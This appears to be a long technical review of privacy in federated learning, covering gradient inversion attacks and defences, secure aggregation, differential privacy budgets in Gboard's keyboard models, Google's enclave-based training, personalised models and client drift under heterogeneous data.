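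- **The task.** Most text attacks targeted models that classify text, whereas language models in practical use mainly generate it. Generation produces an error at every word instead of one per text, which changes the gradients. This objection still has some force, since Sami and colleagues also tested classification.

Du and colleagues' own results weaken the argument about partial updates. In the image network GoogLeNet, they attacked the gradient of one block with 2.27% of the parameters. The reconstruction scored 0.088, compared with 0.205 for the full gradient, because the smaller gradient was easier to match.

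### The state of the model

Du and colleagues tested the attack on nine image networks over 100 rounds of training and found that it worked only in the early rounds. For one network, VGG-11, reconstruction quality fell below 10 decibels, the level they count as no leak, after about 15 rounds and stayed there. Hatamizadeh and colleagues instead found sharper reconstructions late in training.

Two differences in the set-up may explain this. Hatamizadeh and colleagues started from a network already trained on general photographs, and they gave the attacker the batch-normalisation statistics, a level 4 assumption. The sharper pictures also revealed less than they appeared to, because, except for the client with one image, they resembled real chest X-rays but matched none in the training set.

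An attacker who wants to recover text doesn't have to attack a model early in its training. In practice, people usually train a language model by fine-tuning a published one, as *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) points out in arguing that researchers have underestimated the threat. DAGER attacked GPT-2 and Llama 2, both published models of this kind.

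The network's design also affects whether these attacks succeed. Many image networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next layers and add it to their output. These connections make training easier, but they also create another route for information about the data to reach the gradient. In ResNets, removing any one skip connection raised LPIPS above 0.1.

### Altering the update before sending it

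Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth. Du and colleagues tested whether this and other simple changes would stop an attack:

- **Quantisation** stores each number with less precision. Using two bits per number blocked the attacks on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell by no more than 5%.
- **Sparsification** sends only the largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. It usually worked.
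- **Added noise** also worked, at some cost in accuracy.
- **Clipping** limits extreme values. It had almost no effect on the attacks, even when the limit was tight enough to damage accuracy.

The result for quantisation is fairly strong, because the victim in these tests had ten images and took one training step, so longer training did not help the defences. But Du and colleagues counted an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable, which few products could tolerate. An attack designed for altered gradients also succeeded in some cases. On CIFAR-100, it scored 0.053 and 0.045 against clipping on two networks, and 0.091 against sparsification on one of them.

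These defences may work less well for text. The TIGER attack, for example, tolerates small amounts of noise. Kalikman and colleagues, who developed TIGER, warn that the failure of a fragile attack can make the underlying risk look smaller than it is. *SOMP* also includes a test with added noise, but the test is exploratory and uses only one sentence at a time.

### How sensitive the recovered data is

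A reconstructed image can resemble the original and still reveal little. Du and colleagues recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and the backgrounds of other pictures but not the writing in them. Attacks that rely on an image generator also did badly on pictures unlike those the generator was trained on.

A small error can also make text lose its meaning. Du and colleagues give the example of "The cat is on the mat" being recovered with "hat" as its last word. But an attack that recovers 95% or more of the words is likely to recover most names, addresses and passwords.

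An attacker can sometimes work out which labels a batch contains, and how many of each, without recovering the examples. The labels alone can be private, because in a shopping model they might reveal what someone bought, and in a keyboard model they are the words the user typed.

### Whether clients can detect tampering

Du and colleagues dismissed tampering because clients could detect it, but some newer attacks aim to avoid detection. In SEER, for instance, the attacker trains the doctored model together with a secret decoder, so the model's parameters show no obvious pattern.

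Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that no such attack can be both effective and well hidden under realistic conditions. SEER relies on batch normalisation, in which a network adjusts each example using averages over the whole batch. This lets the attacker single out one example, such as the darkest image in a batch. Many newer networks, including most language models, adjust each example separately. Several local steps also overwrite the attacker's changes. Wang and Li built a detector that runs five trial steps in under a second, but their main results show it catching only one attack, on one image network.

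*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of four attacks, including SEER, using the original code for each. Its checks look for units that are near-copies of one another, and compare the new model's errors and gradients on the client's data with those of the last model the client trained.

The checks caught every doctored model in every set-up. False alarms were rare in most set-ups, but in two simulations with ten clients the checks flagged 34% and 24% of normal rounds. Less sensitive settings cut these figures to about 4%, and the checks still caught nearly all the attacks.

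This is good evidence that a hospital could protect itself from the published attacks on image models, but weaker evidence that a phone could. A phone that joins training only once has no earlier model to compare with the new one, so Carletti and colleagues have such clients use a random model instead, which is a much poorer reference. Even in their test of occasional participation, 30% of clients joined each round. The company that runs the server often writes the phone's software as well, so a dishonest company could leave the checks out.

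Neither study tested its detector on a language model. In MineGrad, the tampering attack on LoRA, the server sends out a useless model, which a comparison of errors ought to expose. Diana and colleagues, who recovered exact rows from tables of data, assumed that clients don't check the model. An attacker who knew about the checks could also try to design an attack that evades them.

### Text messages and hospital images

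The researchers in these studies attacked simulated clients and supplied the clients' data themselves. Du et al., Hatamizadeh et al. and Carletti et al. describe no theft of data from a system in use. A client can't notice a passive attack, so an absence of reported cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

One person's messages are easier for an attacker to recover than a hospital's images. Twenty messages of ten words are about 200 tokens, well below GPT-2's width of 768, and extra training steps on them would not hide the words. The attacker can test each token in turn and often recover the exact text. A hospital that trains on 512 scans in batches of eight takes 64 steps in a single pass. The attacker must then reconstruct hundreds of detailed images at once, and even a close likeness may lack the detail that identifies a patient. A hospital can also keep earlier models and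 have its staff inspect new ones.

This comparison assumes the operator can see one person's update and that nobody has added noise to it. It also assumes a model like GPT-2. The models phones can train are much smaller and usually narrower, so fewer tokens fit within the limit. The hospital's advantage comes partly from working with images. If it trained a language model on a few doctors' notes at a time, its updates could be as revealing as a phone's.

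## What aggregation, added noise and sealed servers protect

An operator can design its system so that it never sees any individual user's update, which keeps the user's data from the operator during training. It can also add noise during training, which limits what anyone with access to the finished model can learn about users' data. For a keyboard model, that includes everyone who has the app.

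*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper, says that Google prioritised adding noise for its keyboard's language models because far more people can examine a released model than can reach the server that receives the updates. Google protected the updates mostly through access controls, code reviews and a separate team that ran the training service and kept no record of individual updates. These rules are sensible, but users cannot check that Google follows them.

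### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server add up clients' updates without seeing any of them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a protocol in which each pair of clients agrees on a random number called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

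Suppose three clients have the updates 4, 7 and 2. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 35, clients 1 and 3 share 60, and clients 2 and 3 share 81. In each pair, the higher-numbered client adds the mask. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12.

| Client | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −35 − 60 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | +35 − 81 | 61 |
| 3 | 2 | +60 + 81 | 43 |
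| Sum | 13 | 0 | 113, which wraps to 13 |

The server obtains the sum of the updates, 13. The 43 from client 3 gives no information about that client's update, because a mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so any update could have been masked to 43.

A real update is a long list of numbers, and so is each mask. As *DisAgg* (2026) writes it, client i sends

x_i + Σ_{j<i} m_ij − Σ_{j>i} m_ij

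where x_i is its update and m_ij is the mask it shares with client j. Clients never send the masks themselves. Each pair uses a cryptographic key exchange to agree on a short secret, and both sides expand it into the same long list of random-looking numbers. The server passes the clients' public keys along but can't work out the secrets from them.

Phones often drop out, which leaves masks that don't cancel. If client 3 disappears, the server adds 9 and 61 and gets 70 instead of 11. Clients therefore split their secrets into shares at the start and give them to one another, so that enough of the remaining clients can help the server recover the missing masks, 60 and 81. But if client 3 was only slow and its 43 arrives later, the server can subtract the two masks and read the update, 2. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask of its own. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the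 server recovers the private mask of every client that finished and the shared masks of every client that dropped out, but never both for the same client.

The number of pairs sharing masks grows quickly, reaching about 21 million in a round with 6,500 phones. In a later version of the protocol, each client shares masks with only a limited number of others, which reduces the server's work from roughly N² to N log N for N clients.

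### What a sum still reveals

The server gets the exact sum, which is sometimes enough to work out one client's update. If the operator secretly controls clients 1 and 2, it can subtract their updates, 4 and 7, from the sum of 13 to find client 3's. The Gboard white paper therefore assumes that enough participants are honest and that the server carries out the key exchange correctly.

The attack in which one client recovered others' sentences showed that gradients from honest clients can also reveal which words people typed, even after mixing. If one person among 5,000 types an unusual word, the summed gradients show that somebody typed it.

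*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) analyses the leak using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. With no added noise, only the other clients' updates conceal any one client's contribution. They conceal it well if there are many of them and they are hard to predict.

The published result can also leak information about the people whose data went into it. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), several institutions compute a common summary of their donors' immune cells, and secure aggregation hides what each institution contributed. But the published summary still tends to fit those donors better than it fits other people. Someone who already has a person's record can therefore attempt a membership inference attack, checking how well the summary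 fits the record to guess whether that person's data was included.

### Differential privacy, clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about one person, whatever else an attacker knows. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one user's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

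Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One person's data can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.1, so an observer learns very little from the result about whether the person took part. The multiplier rises to about 2.7 if ε is 1 and about 22,000 if ε is 10.

This definition is "user-level" because D and D′ differ by all the data one user contributed. Example-level privacy is weaker and covers one training example at a time. A person who has typed the same phone number in 20 messages needs user-level privacy, because an example-level ε of 1 allows a combined ε of about 20 across those messages.

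To achieve user-level privacy, developers first limit how much one user can change the shared model. Clipping multiplies an update g by

min(1, C/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the update's length and C is the limit. With C = 1, an update of (3, 4), whose length is 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). An update of (0.3, 0.4) is short enough to stay as it is.

Then the server adds random noise to the sum. Suppose 10,000 clients take part and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. After the server divides by 10,000, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.0005. One user can move the average by at most 0.0001, so the noise hides that user's contribution. But if the clients' updates raise a parameter by 0.1 on average, that change is 200 times the noise and is still clearly visible. With more clients, the server can therefore provide the same privacy with less loss of accuracy.

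The noise has to increase with the number of rounds, because each round gives an attacker another look at the same people. In the method of Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, the noise added to the average is proportional to

C√(T ln(1/δ)) / (Nε)

for N users who all take part in T rounds. Twice as many users need half the noise, and four times as many rounds need twice the noise. Gboard's training algorithms choose the noise for different rounds together, so that some of it cancels as the rounds add up, and they limit how often each phone may take part.

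If the server adds the noise, users have to trust it with the exact sum. Each phone can instead add a little noise before secure aggregation, so that the server sees only a noisy sum. Without secure aggregation, each phone must add enough noise to protect its own update. With 10,000 phones, the noise in the sum is then 100 times as large as one phone's noise.

#### Measuring the budget with zCDP

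Google often reports its privacy budgets in zCDP, or zero-concentrated differential privacy, which uses a single number, ρ. While ε limits the worst case for any result, ρ limits an average-based measure of the distance between the results with and without a user's data, called the Rényi divergence. The condition is that, for every order α above 1,

D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα

For ordinary Gaussian noise, ρ is the square of one user's largest possible influence divided by twice the noise variance. In the example with 10,000 clients, ρ is 1²/(2 × 5²) = 0.02 per round. Budgets in zCDP add up, so a user who takes part in ten such rounds has a total ρ of 0.2.

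A standard formula converts ρ into an upper bound on ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

Because of the square root, cutting ρ to a third does not cut ε to a third.

### Gboard's budgets up to 2024

In February 2022, Google released a Spanish next-word model for Spain with ρ = 0.81. Google Research converts this to ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, slightly tighter than the 9.4 from the simple formula. It describes the model as the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal guarantee.

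By February 2024, all of Gboard's neural next-word models, more than 30 in total, had a differential privacy guarantee, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 (lower means stronger privacy). The ε for the Spain model had fallen from 8.9 to 5.37 and then to 3.42. The last reduction came entirely from a better noise algorithm, without using more phones in each round.

The best result came from Brazil, where Google could draw on a much larger population. Each round used more than 12,000 phones, and each phone joined at most two of the 2,000 rounds.

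Google Research calls ε = 10 reasonable for machine learning and ε = 1 strong. "Reasonable" is generous, because even ε = 8.9 allows one user's data to make a result up to about 7,300 times as likely. A result with a probability of 1 in 10,000 without that user's data could have a probability of 73% with it. Google Research replies that tests on real models suggest they leak less than the worst case allows. That is plausible, but such tests can only show that the attacks people tried did not work.

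Only two of the models, those for Spanish in Spain and English in the United States, also used secure aggregation. For the rest, Google limited what the released model could reveal, but users still had to trust the company's internal rules about individual updates.

### Google's enclave system of 2026

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described a system that replaces gradients from phones with encrypted training data, and in October Daly and colleagues announced it publicly. Gboard already uses it. Training happens in enclaves, which can prove to outsiders which program they run. It works like this:

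1. A key service, which itself runs in enclaves, gives the phone an encryption key and an access policy. The policy contains the complete Python training program and digital fingerprints of the software that will run it.
2. The phone checks that Google has published the key service's software and the policy in a public log.
3. The phone encrypts its training examples, ties them to that policy and uploads them. It has no further work to do.
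4. When training starts, the key service checks the enclaves' software against the policy. It hands over the decryption keys only if they match.
5. The enclaves train the model with clipping and noise. Google receives only the noisy versions of the model that the program releases.

Google can't gain extra information by repeating part of the training. If it could run a round many times with fresh noise, it could average the results and remove most of the noise. To prevent this, the key service records the program's progress. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because that would release the model from round 200 again.

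The decryption keys expire, which limits how long anyone can use the data. If keys last 30 days and phones upload for six days, 24 days remain for training. The key service enforces this limit only on a best-effort basis.

#### More phones and less noise

| | Earlier system | Enclave system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Japanese model, 3,000 rounds** | | |
| Phones that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
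| **English model, first 5,000 rounds** | | |
| Most rounds any phone joined | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses of a phone's data | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise setting needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| **Live test of English models** | | |
| Privacy budget, ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the earlier system, 35.5 million phones were available during the Japanese model's 38 days of training, but 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones had a better chance of taking part if they were available often or when few others were. The enclave system collected its 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Both systems used data from 6,500 phones in each round, so a contributing phone took part about 1.1 times on average in the enclave system and 2.3 times in the earlier one.

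Much of the privacy gain comes from scheduling when each phone's data is used. Once all the data is in storage, the program can spread each phone's contributions as evenly and as far apart as possible, so it needs less noise for the same privacy budget. With the earlier system, Google had to wait for whichever phones happened to be charging.

The live test compared English models on groups of 3.5 million phones each. People typed as fast with the new model as with the existing one and changed about as many words. Google recalculated the existing model's figure of 0.641 for the same noise algorithm, so the comparison is fair. Under the simple conversion formula at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε is at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the existing one. This lowers the worst-case multiplier from about 4,100 to about 106, a large improvement, but ε is still well above 1.

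The new system has so far trained models with at most 10 million parameters, which phones could have trained themselves. The experiments used as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may need enclaves with graphics processors and faster communication between machines. In principle, the system removes the limits that phones place on model size, but nobody has shown that it can train a large language model on private data.

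### What users have to trust instead

Gradient inversion needs an update from one client. In the enclave system, phones don't send updates, and the enclaves compute the gradients where the operator can't see them. But the original text is now on Google's servers in encrypted form, and an attacker who broke into the enclave could read it without having to reconstruct it. The noise would still limit what the released model reveals, but it doesn't protect data that leaks before training.

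Users therefore depend on the hardware. Google's system uses AMD and Intel processors. An AMD processor encrypts an enclave's memory with keys that the software managing the server never has. It also signs a measurement of the program the enclave started with, and outsiders can check the signature against AMD's certificates (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). The signature proves which program started, but not that the program is free of mistakes.

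Someone also has to read the training program to check that it protects privacy, because the system doesn't check this and the program's author is responsible for adding enough noise. If Google published a program that leaked data, phones would accept it, and users would have to rely on outside experts to notice it in the public log. The operator may also load unpublished settings and private code that prepares each user's data. Daly and colleagues argue that this can't weaken the guarantee, because the code handles each user's data separately and auditors can see how the public program treats the code's output. This argument holds if the public program then clips each user's contribution.

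Phone owners could already opt out of the earlier system and, with considerable effort, inspect the software on their phones, but they could not check what the server did. The new system is a real improvement in that respect, although it still depends on the phone's software to run the checks properly, and Google writes that software too.

#### Side channels

An enclave can leak information without anyone breaking its encryption. A side channel is something an outsider can observe about a computation, such as how long it takes or how much memory it uses, that depends on the secret data. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, looked for side channels in Google's own platform that a hypothetical insider could use to get around differential privacy. They listed six:

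| What an insider could observe | State of the defence |
| --- | --- |
| Length of encrypted messages between enclaves | In use: random padding |
| Amount of memory an enclave uses | Designed |
| Timing of messages | Open research |
| Where the enclave reads and writes data | Open research |
| Which parts of the program it runs | Open research |
| When encrypted data in memory changes | Open research |

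Message length was a problem because a list of categories gets longer when someone adds a new one. Bell-Clark and colleagues studied counting queries like this, not model training. Training messages may be safer, since updates to a given model are usually the same length whatever the data. Memory access could be a greater concern, because a language model looks up a different entry for each word.

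Chips also have flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. The attack shows why a processor's signature is weaker evidence than a mathematical proof, though it is not an attack on Google's system. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, say that researchers regularly find new side channels and are likely to find more.

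One design runs secure aggregation inside an enclave, so that no server ever decrypts one person's data, even if the hardware's protections fail. Each phone sends a single message and doesn't have to stay online for several rounds. Google plans to use this to measure how well Android's safety features work. The method suits statistics that phones can compute and servers can add up. Using it for training would mean computing gradients on phones again, so the phones would again limit the size of the model.

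The Electronic Frontier Foundation is more sceptical about enclaves in private messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) assume that a conversation is private to the people in it. Enclaves give weaker assurance of that privacy than keeping messages on the participants' own devices, because enclave hardware can fail.

### Why a personal model can't have the same guarantee

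A personal model is supposed to behave differently because of its user's data, but differential privacy makes a model behave almost the same whether or not one user's data went into it.

Suppose a model trained without a user's data would complete "my sister's name is" correctly with probability 0.001. If training on the user's messages has ε = 1 and a negligible δ, that probability can rise to at most 0.001 × e, or about 0.0027. The guarantee covers anything people compute from the model, including its answers. A model that has properly learned the name would give it almost every time, so it can't have this guarantee for that user. At ε = 4.7 the limit is about 0.11. At ε = 8.9 the limit exceeds 1, so the guarantee allows the model to learn the name but offers little protection.

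Recommendations have the same problem. A shop might have 100 products, each the best choice for some customer. If its recommendation has to satisfy ε = 1 with respect to the customer's own preferences, the shop can be at most 2.7 times as likely to show a product to the customer who wants it as to anyone else. Adding up the probabilities shows that it can pick the right product only about 2.7% of the time on average, compared with 1% if it chose at random.

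More data doesn't solve this. Shariff and Sheffet (2018), in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, proved that a recommender under the standard definition of differential privacy essentially has to ignore the customer's preferences, so its losses keep growing in proportion to the number of recommendations. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) gives the intuition: the recommender must give every choice a minimum probability, even after the data have made it certain that some are bad.

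### A private shared part and a personal part

The usual solution is to let a user's own results depend on that user's data as much as necessary, and to protect the data only from everyone else. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) introduced this idea, called joint differential privacy, for a system that suggests a move to each player in a game. A good suggestion has to depend on the player's own preferences, but the suggestions to other players need not reveal those preferences.

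If M₋ᵢ is everything the system gives to users other than i, and D and D′ differ only in user i's data, the condition is

Pr[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The model has a shared part and a personal part. The server trains the shared part with ordinary differential privacy and sends it to everyone. Each user then combines it with their own private data to train the personal part, which nobody else receives. This arrangement, known as the billboard model, automatically satisfies joint differential privacy, so even if all the other users pool their models, they learn little about the remaining user.

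In *Differentially Private Model Personalization*, Jain, Rush and colleagues applied differential privacy to models in which a shared layer reduces each input to a few useful features and a small personal layer uses them to make the prediction. A user with too few examples to train the whole model may have plenty to train the personal layer. Users fit their personal layers to the current shared layer, then the server updates the shared layer, adding noise, and the two steps repeat.

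Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, developed a private version of FedRep, another method that alternates between training the shared layer and the personal layer. Users keep their data and send only gradients for the shared layer. The paper proves that, for simple linear models, the extra error from privacy shrinks with the square of the number of users. Noise doesn't add to the error from fitting the personal layer, which depends on how many examples the user has.

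Bietti and colleagues tested how much a model should learn in its personal part, using models that predicted the tags on questions from 500 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. Without added noise, a mixture of shared and personal learning did best. With noise, the best models relied much more on the personal part, because training it does not reduce privacy. But purely personal models did poorly on handwritten digits, where each of 1,000 users had only about 100 training images. A neural network with no shared training did especially badly, since its lower layers kept their random starting values.

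Joint differential privacy protects a user only if nobody else sees that user's personal part. The 2023 paper on recommendations rejected it because the platform in its setting would see each recommendation. A personal adapter that stays on a phone fits the definition well. If a company stores the adapter on its own servers or reads the adapter's answers, the assumption that only the user sees the personal part no longer holds.

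## How differences between users pull a shared model apart

A federated model can keep everyone's data private and still serve some users badly, because people type different things and want different suggestions. Researchers describe data that differs systematically between users as heterogeneous, or non-IID, which means that the users' examples don't look like random draws from one common pool.

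### Which differences one model can absorb

| Difference | Keyboard example |
| --- | --- |
| Different words | A nurse types the names of drugs, and a plumber types the names of pipe fittings |
| Different frequencies of the same words | Two people both write "pot" and "put", but the gardener writes "pot" far more often |
| Different meanings for the same input | After "love from", one user wants "Anna" and another wants "Tom" |
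| Different amounts of data | One user sends 200 messages a day, and another sends two |
| Different availability | One phone charges on Wi-Fi every night, and another hardly ever does |

A large enough model can handle differences in vocabulary. It can learn what usually follows the name of a drug and what usually follows the name of a pipe fitting, and the two rarely conflict.

Differences in how often users write a word are harder to handle. A quick swipe across neighbouring keys may fit "pot" and "put" equally well. If the rest of the sentence makes one of them obvious, the user's habits don't matter. Otherwise, the best guess depends on how often that user writes each word.

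A shared model cannot satisfy users who want different answers to the same input. Suppose half the users want "Anna" after "love from" and half want "Tom". A model given only those two words makes the same top suggestion to everyone, so it will be wrong for at least half of them. More data or a larger model would not help. The model needs information about the user, either in its input, such as earlier messages, or in personal parameters.

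A user's influence on the shared model depends on how much data they have and how often their phone is available. Federated averaging weights users by amount of data, so a user with 200 messages counts 100 times as much as a user with two. Phones that are rarely available contribute less, as they did in Google's earlier system. An operator can change the weighting, but it can't learn from data that never reaches training.

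### How local training causes client drift

Federated averaging may not reach even the best possible shared model. During a round, each client's parameters move towards the values that suit its own data, a movement known as client drift. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) showed that this drift can make training slow and unstable even when every client takes part in every round.

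Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and two clients with equal weight. Their errors are

f₁(x) = ½x²

f₂(x) = ½ × 3(x − 1)²

Client 1 does best at x = 0 and client 2 at x = 1. The curvatures are 1 and 3, so at the same distance from its optimum, client 2's error rises three times as steeply as client 1's. The gradients, x and 3(x − 1), cancel at x = 0.75, where the average error is lowest.

With a step size of 0.1, each local step takes client 1 a tenth of the way to 0 and client 2 three tenths of the way to 1. After H steps, client 1 has reached 0.9^H × x and client 2 has reached 1 − 0.7^H × (1 − x). The server averages the two. The shared model stops changing when this average equals the x that the server sent out, which happens at

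x = (1 − 0.7^H) / [(1 − 0.9^H) + (1 − 0.7^H)]

| Local steps per round | Where the shared model settles | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.210 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.250 |

After one step, client 2's steeper error still gives it three times the influence. After many steps, both clients have almost reached their own optima, so the server averages values close to 0 and 1. If the curvatures were equal, the joint optimum would be 0.5, and federated averaging would find it with any number of steps. The bias in this example therefore arises only when the clients differ in both curvature and optimum.

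A smaller step size reduces the bias. With a step size of 0.01 and ten local steps, the model settles at 0.73. But each round then makes about as much progress as a single step of 0.1, so the clients do ten times the work without saving any communication.

The same bias appears with real data. *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (2026) divided about 32,500 records among 32 clients so that each held mostly one label. With four local steps and no randomness in training, federated averaging settled at parameter values about 0.084 from the reference optimum. This distance doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost.

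### FedProx and SCAFFOLD

FedProx, a method from 2018, penalises a client for moving away from the shared model. If x is the shared model the client received, y is the client's own copy and g_i(y) is its gradient, each local step is

y ← y − η[g_i(y) + μ(y − x)]

where η is the step size and μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-client example with ten local steps, μ = 1 moves the settling point only from 0.60 to 0.63. With μ = 10 it is 0.72, but each round closes only 16% of the remaining distance to that point, compared with 81% for plain averaging. FedProx therefore reduces the drift without removing it, and makes training slower.

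SCAFFOLD, the method Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, corrects the direction of each step:

y ← y − η[g_i(y) − c_i + c]

Here c_i is an estimate of the client's own gradient and c is the average of these estimates over all clients. At x = 0.75, client 1's gradient is 0.75, client 2's is −0.75 and the average is 0. Once the estimates have these values, client 1's corrected gradient is 0.75 − 0.75 + 0 = 0. Client 2's is also 0, so the shared model stays at 0.75 however many local steps the clients take.

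After each round, a client updates its estimate, either by computing its gradient at x again or from the distance its parameters moved. The client must keep the estimate until it next takes part, so a phone that trains a given model only once never uses it. *FedAdaVR* (2026) found SCAFFOLD sensitive to the step size when only 1% to 2% of clients joined each round, perhaps because the estimates were out of date.

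Neither method helps with the underlying disagreement. At 0.75, client 1's error is 0.28, although a model of its own could reduce that to zero. SCAFFOLD finds the best compromise, but fitting both clients would require separate parameters or an input that distinguishes them.

### Extreme splits and what followed

Early experiments suggested that differences between clients' data could severely reduce a shared model's accuracy. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) divided standard datasets among ten clients and gave each client examples of only one class. Compared with central training, accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points on handwritten digits, 51 on the small photos of CIFAR-10 and 55 on spoken keywords. With two classes per client, the losses were about 2, 16 and 15 points.

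Zhao and colleagues then varied the split gradually. They measured how far each client's mix of classes was from the overall mix by adding up the differences in each class's share. The second column of the table shows what each distance means in a simple case, where one class makes up the given share of a client's data and the other nine divide the rest equally.

| Distance | Equivalent share of one class | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on spoken keywords |
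| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 1.08 | 64% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| 1.44 | 82% | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| 1.62 | 91% | 69.1% | 75.7% |
| 1.764 | 98% | 54.4% | 58.3% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 44.0% | 44.8% |

Most of the loss in accuracy occurred when clients' data was most heavily concentrated in one class. When nearly two thirds of a client's data came from one class, accuracy fell by less than three points. Giving every client the same small set of examples, equal to 5% of the data, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 30 points, though this requires examples that the operator is free to share.

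Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a simple classifier on handwritten characters held by 100 clients. They either sorted all the data by label before dividing it among the clients, or gave each client 10% of its data at random and sorted only the rest by label. The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach 50% accuracy.

| Passes over local data per round | Averaging, fully sorted | SCAFFOLD, fully sorted | Averaging, 10% random | SCAFFOLD, 10% random |
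| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | Over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

On fully sorted data, extra local training made federated averaging slower, as expected from the two-client example. With only a tenth of the data mixed, extra local training made it faster. FedProx did worst, needing at least 794 rounds in both cases. However, Karimireddy and colleagues fixed its penalty at 1 and acknowledge that tuning might have helped.

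Later studies mostly replaced one-class clients with Dirichlet splits, which draw the clients' shares of each class from a probability distribution. With five clients, one draw might send 15% of the cat photos to one client, 52% to another and 10%, 20% and 3% to the rest. Each class gets a separate draw. A setting called α controls how uneven the shares are. At 0.1, most of a class goes to a few clients, while at 100 the shares are nearly equal.

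### Whether artificial splits overstate the problem

Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* that theory and artificial data splits made federated averaging look worse than it is. They point out that SCAFFOLD needs far fewer rounds than plain averaging on data constructed to differ strongly between users, but performs about the same on many realistic datasets.

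They proposed measuring the harm more directly by starting every client at the best shared model, letting each train locally, and averaging their movements. If the movements cancel, the shared model stays where it was. In the two-client example with ten steps, both clients start at 0.75. Client 1 moves to 0.26 and client 2 moves to 0.99. The average is 0.63, so the shared model drifts by 0.12 from its best value.

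Wang and colleagues measured this drift on two naturally divided datasets, FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer) and Stack Overflow posts (used for next-word prediction). The average drift stayed close to zero on both, although individual clients moved further as they took more steps.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to expect this. People write their letters differently but agree on which letter is an "a", so their examples needn't conflict. They proved that, for a simple linear model in which all clients share the same true relation between inputs and answers, the clients' errors cancel out as the number of clients grows. A system with a million phones would therefore benefit more than one with five hospitals.

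The result is good evidence that federated averaging can find a good shared model for a keyboard, but much weaker evidence that this model will suit every user, because updates from users who want opposite things can also cancel out when averaged. Wang and colleagues suggest considering personalised models when the average drift is large, but some users may need them even when it is zero.

The survey *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that Dirichlet splits with a fixed α can make training look easier than it is, because they mainly vary the mix of labels between clients. Real clients also have very different amounts of data, and they join and leave during training.

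These positions are compatible, because sorting by label creates a sharper conflict than most users have but leaves out other difficulties. Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Dataset Simulation*, likewise object that Dirichlet splits vary only one aspect of the data. They grouped images by overall resemblance, without using labels, which produced larger differences between clients. When the Tiny-ImageNet photo collection was divided among 20 clients, a standard measure of the distance between sets of images was 201, compared with 49 for a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1. But these groups are artificial too, and a bigger difference is not necessarily more realistic. Siomos and colleagues also note that some differences, such as added image noise, may barely affect training because the model can easily learn to ignore them.

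#### Which traits of the data hurt most

The 2026 survey also ranks traits of the data by their effect on how fast and how well federated models train:

| Effect | Traits |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Whether the clients are many devices or a few institutions; variety within each class; separation between classes |
| Medium | Uneven labels between clients; number of classes; size of each input; in network data, how often linked items share a label |
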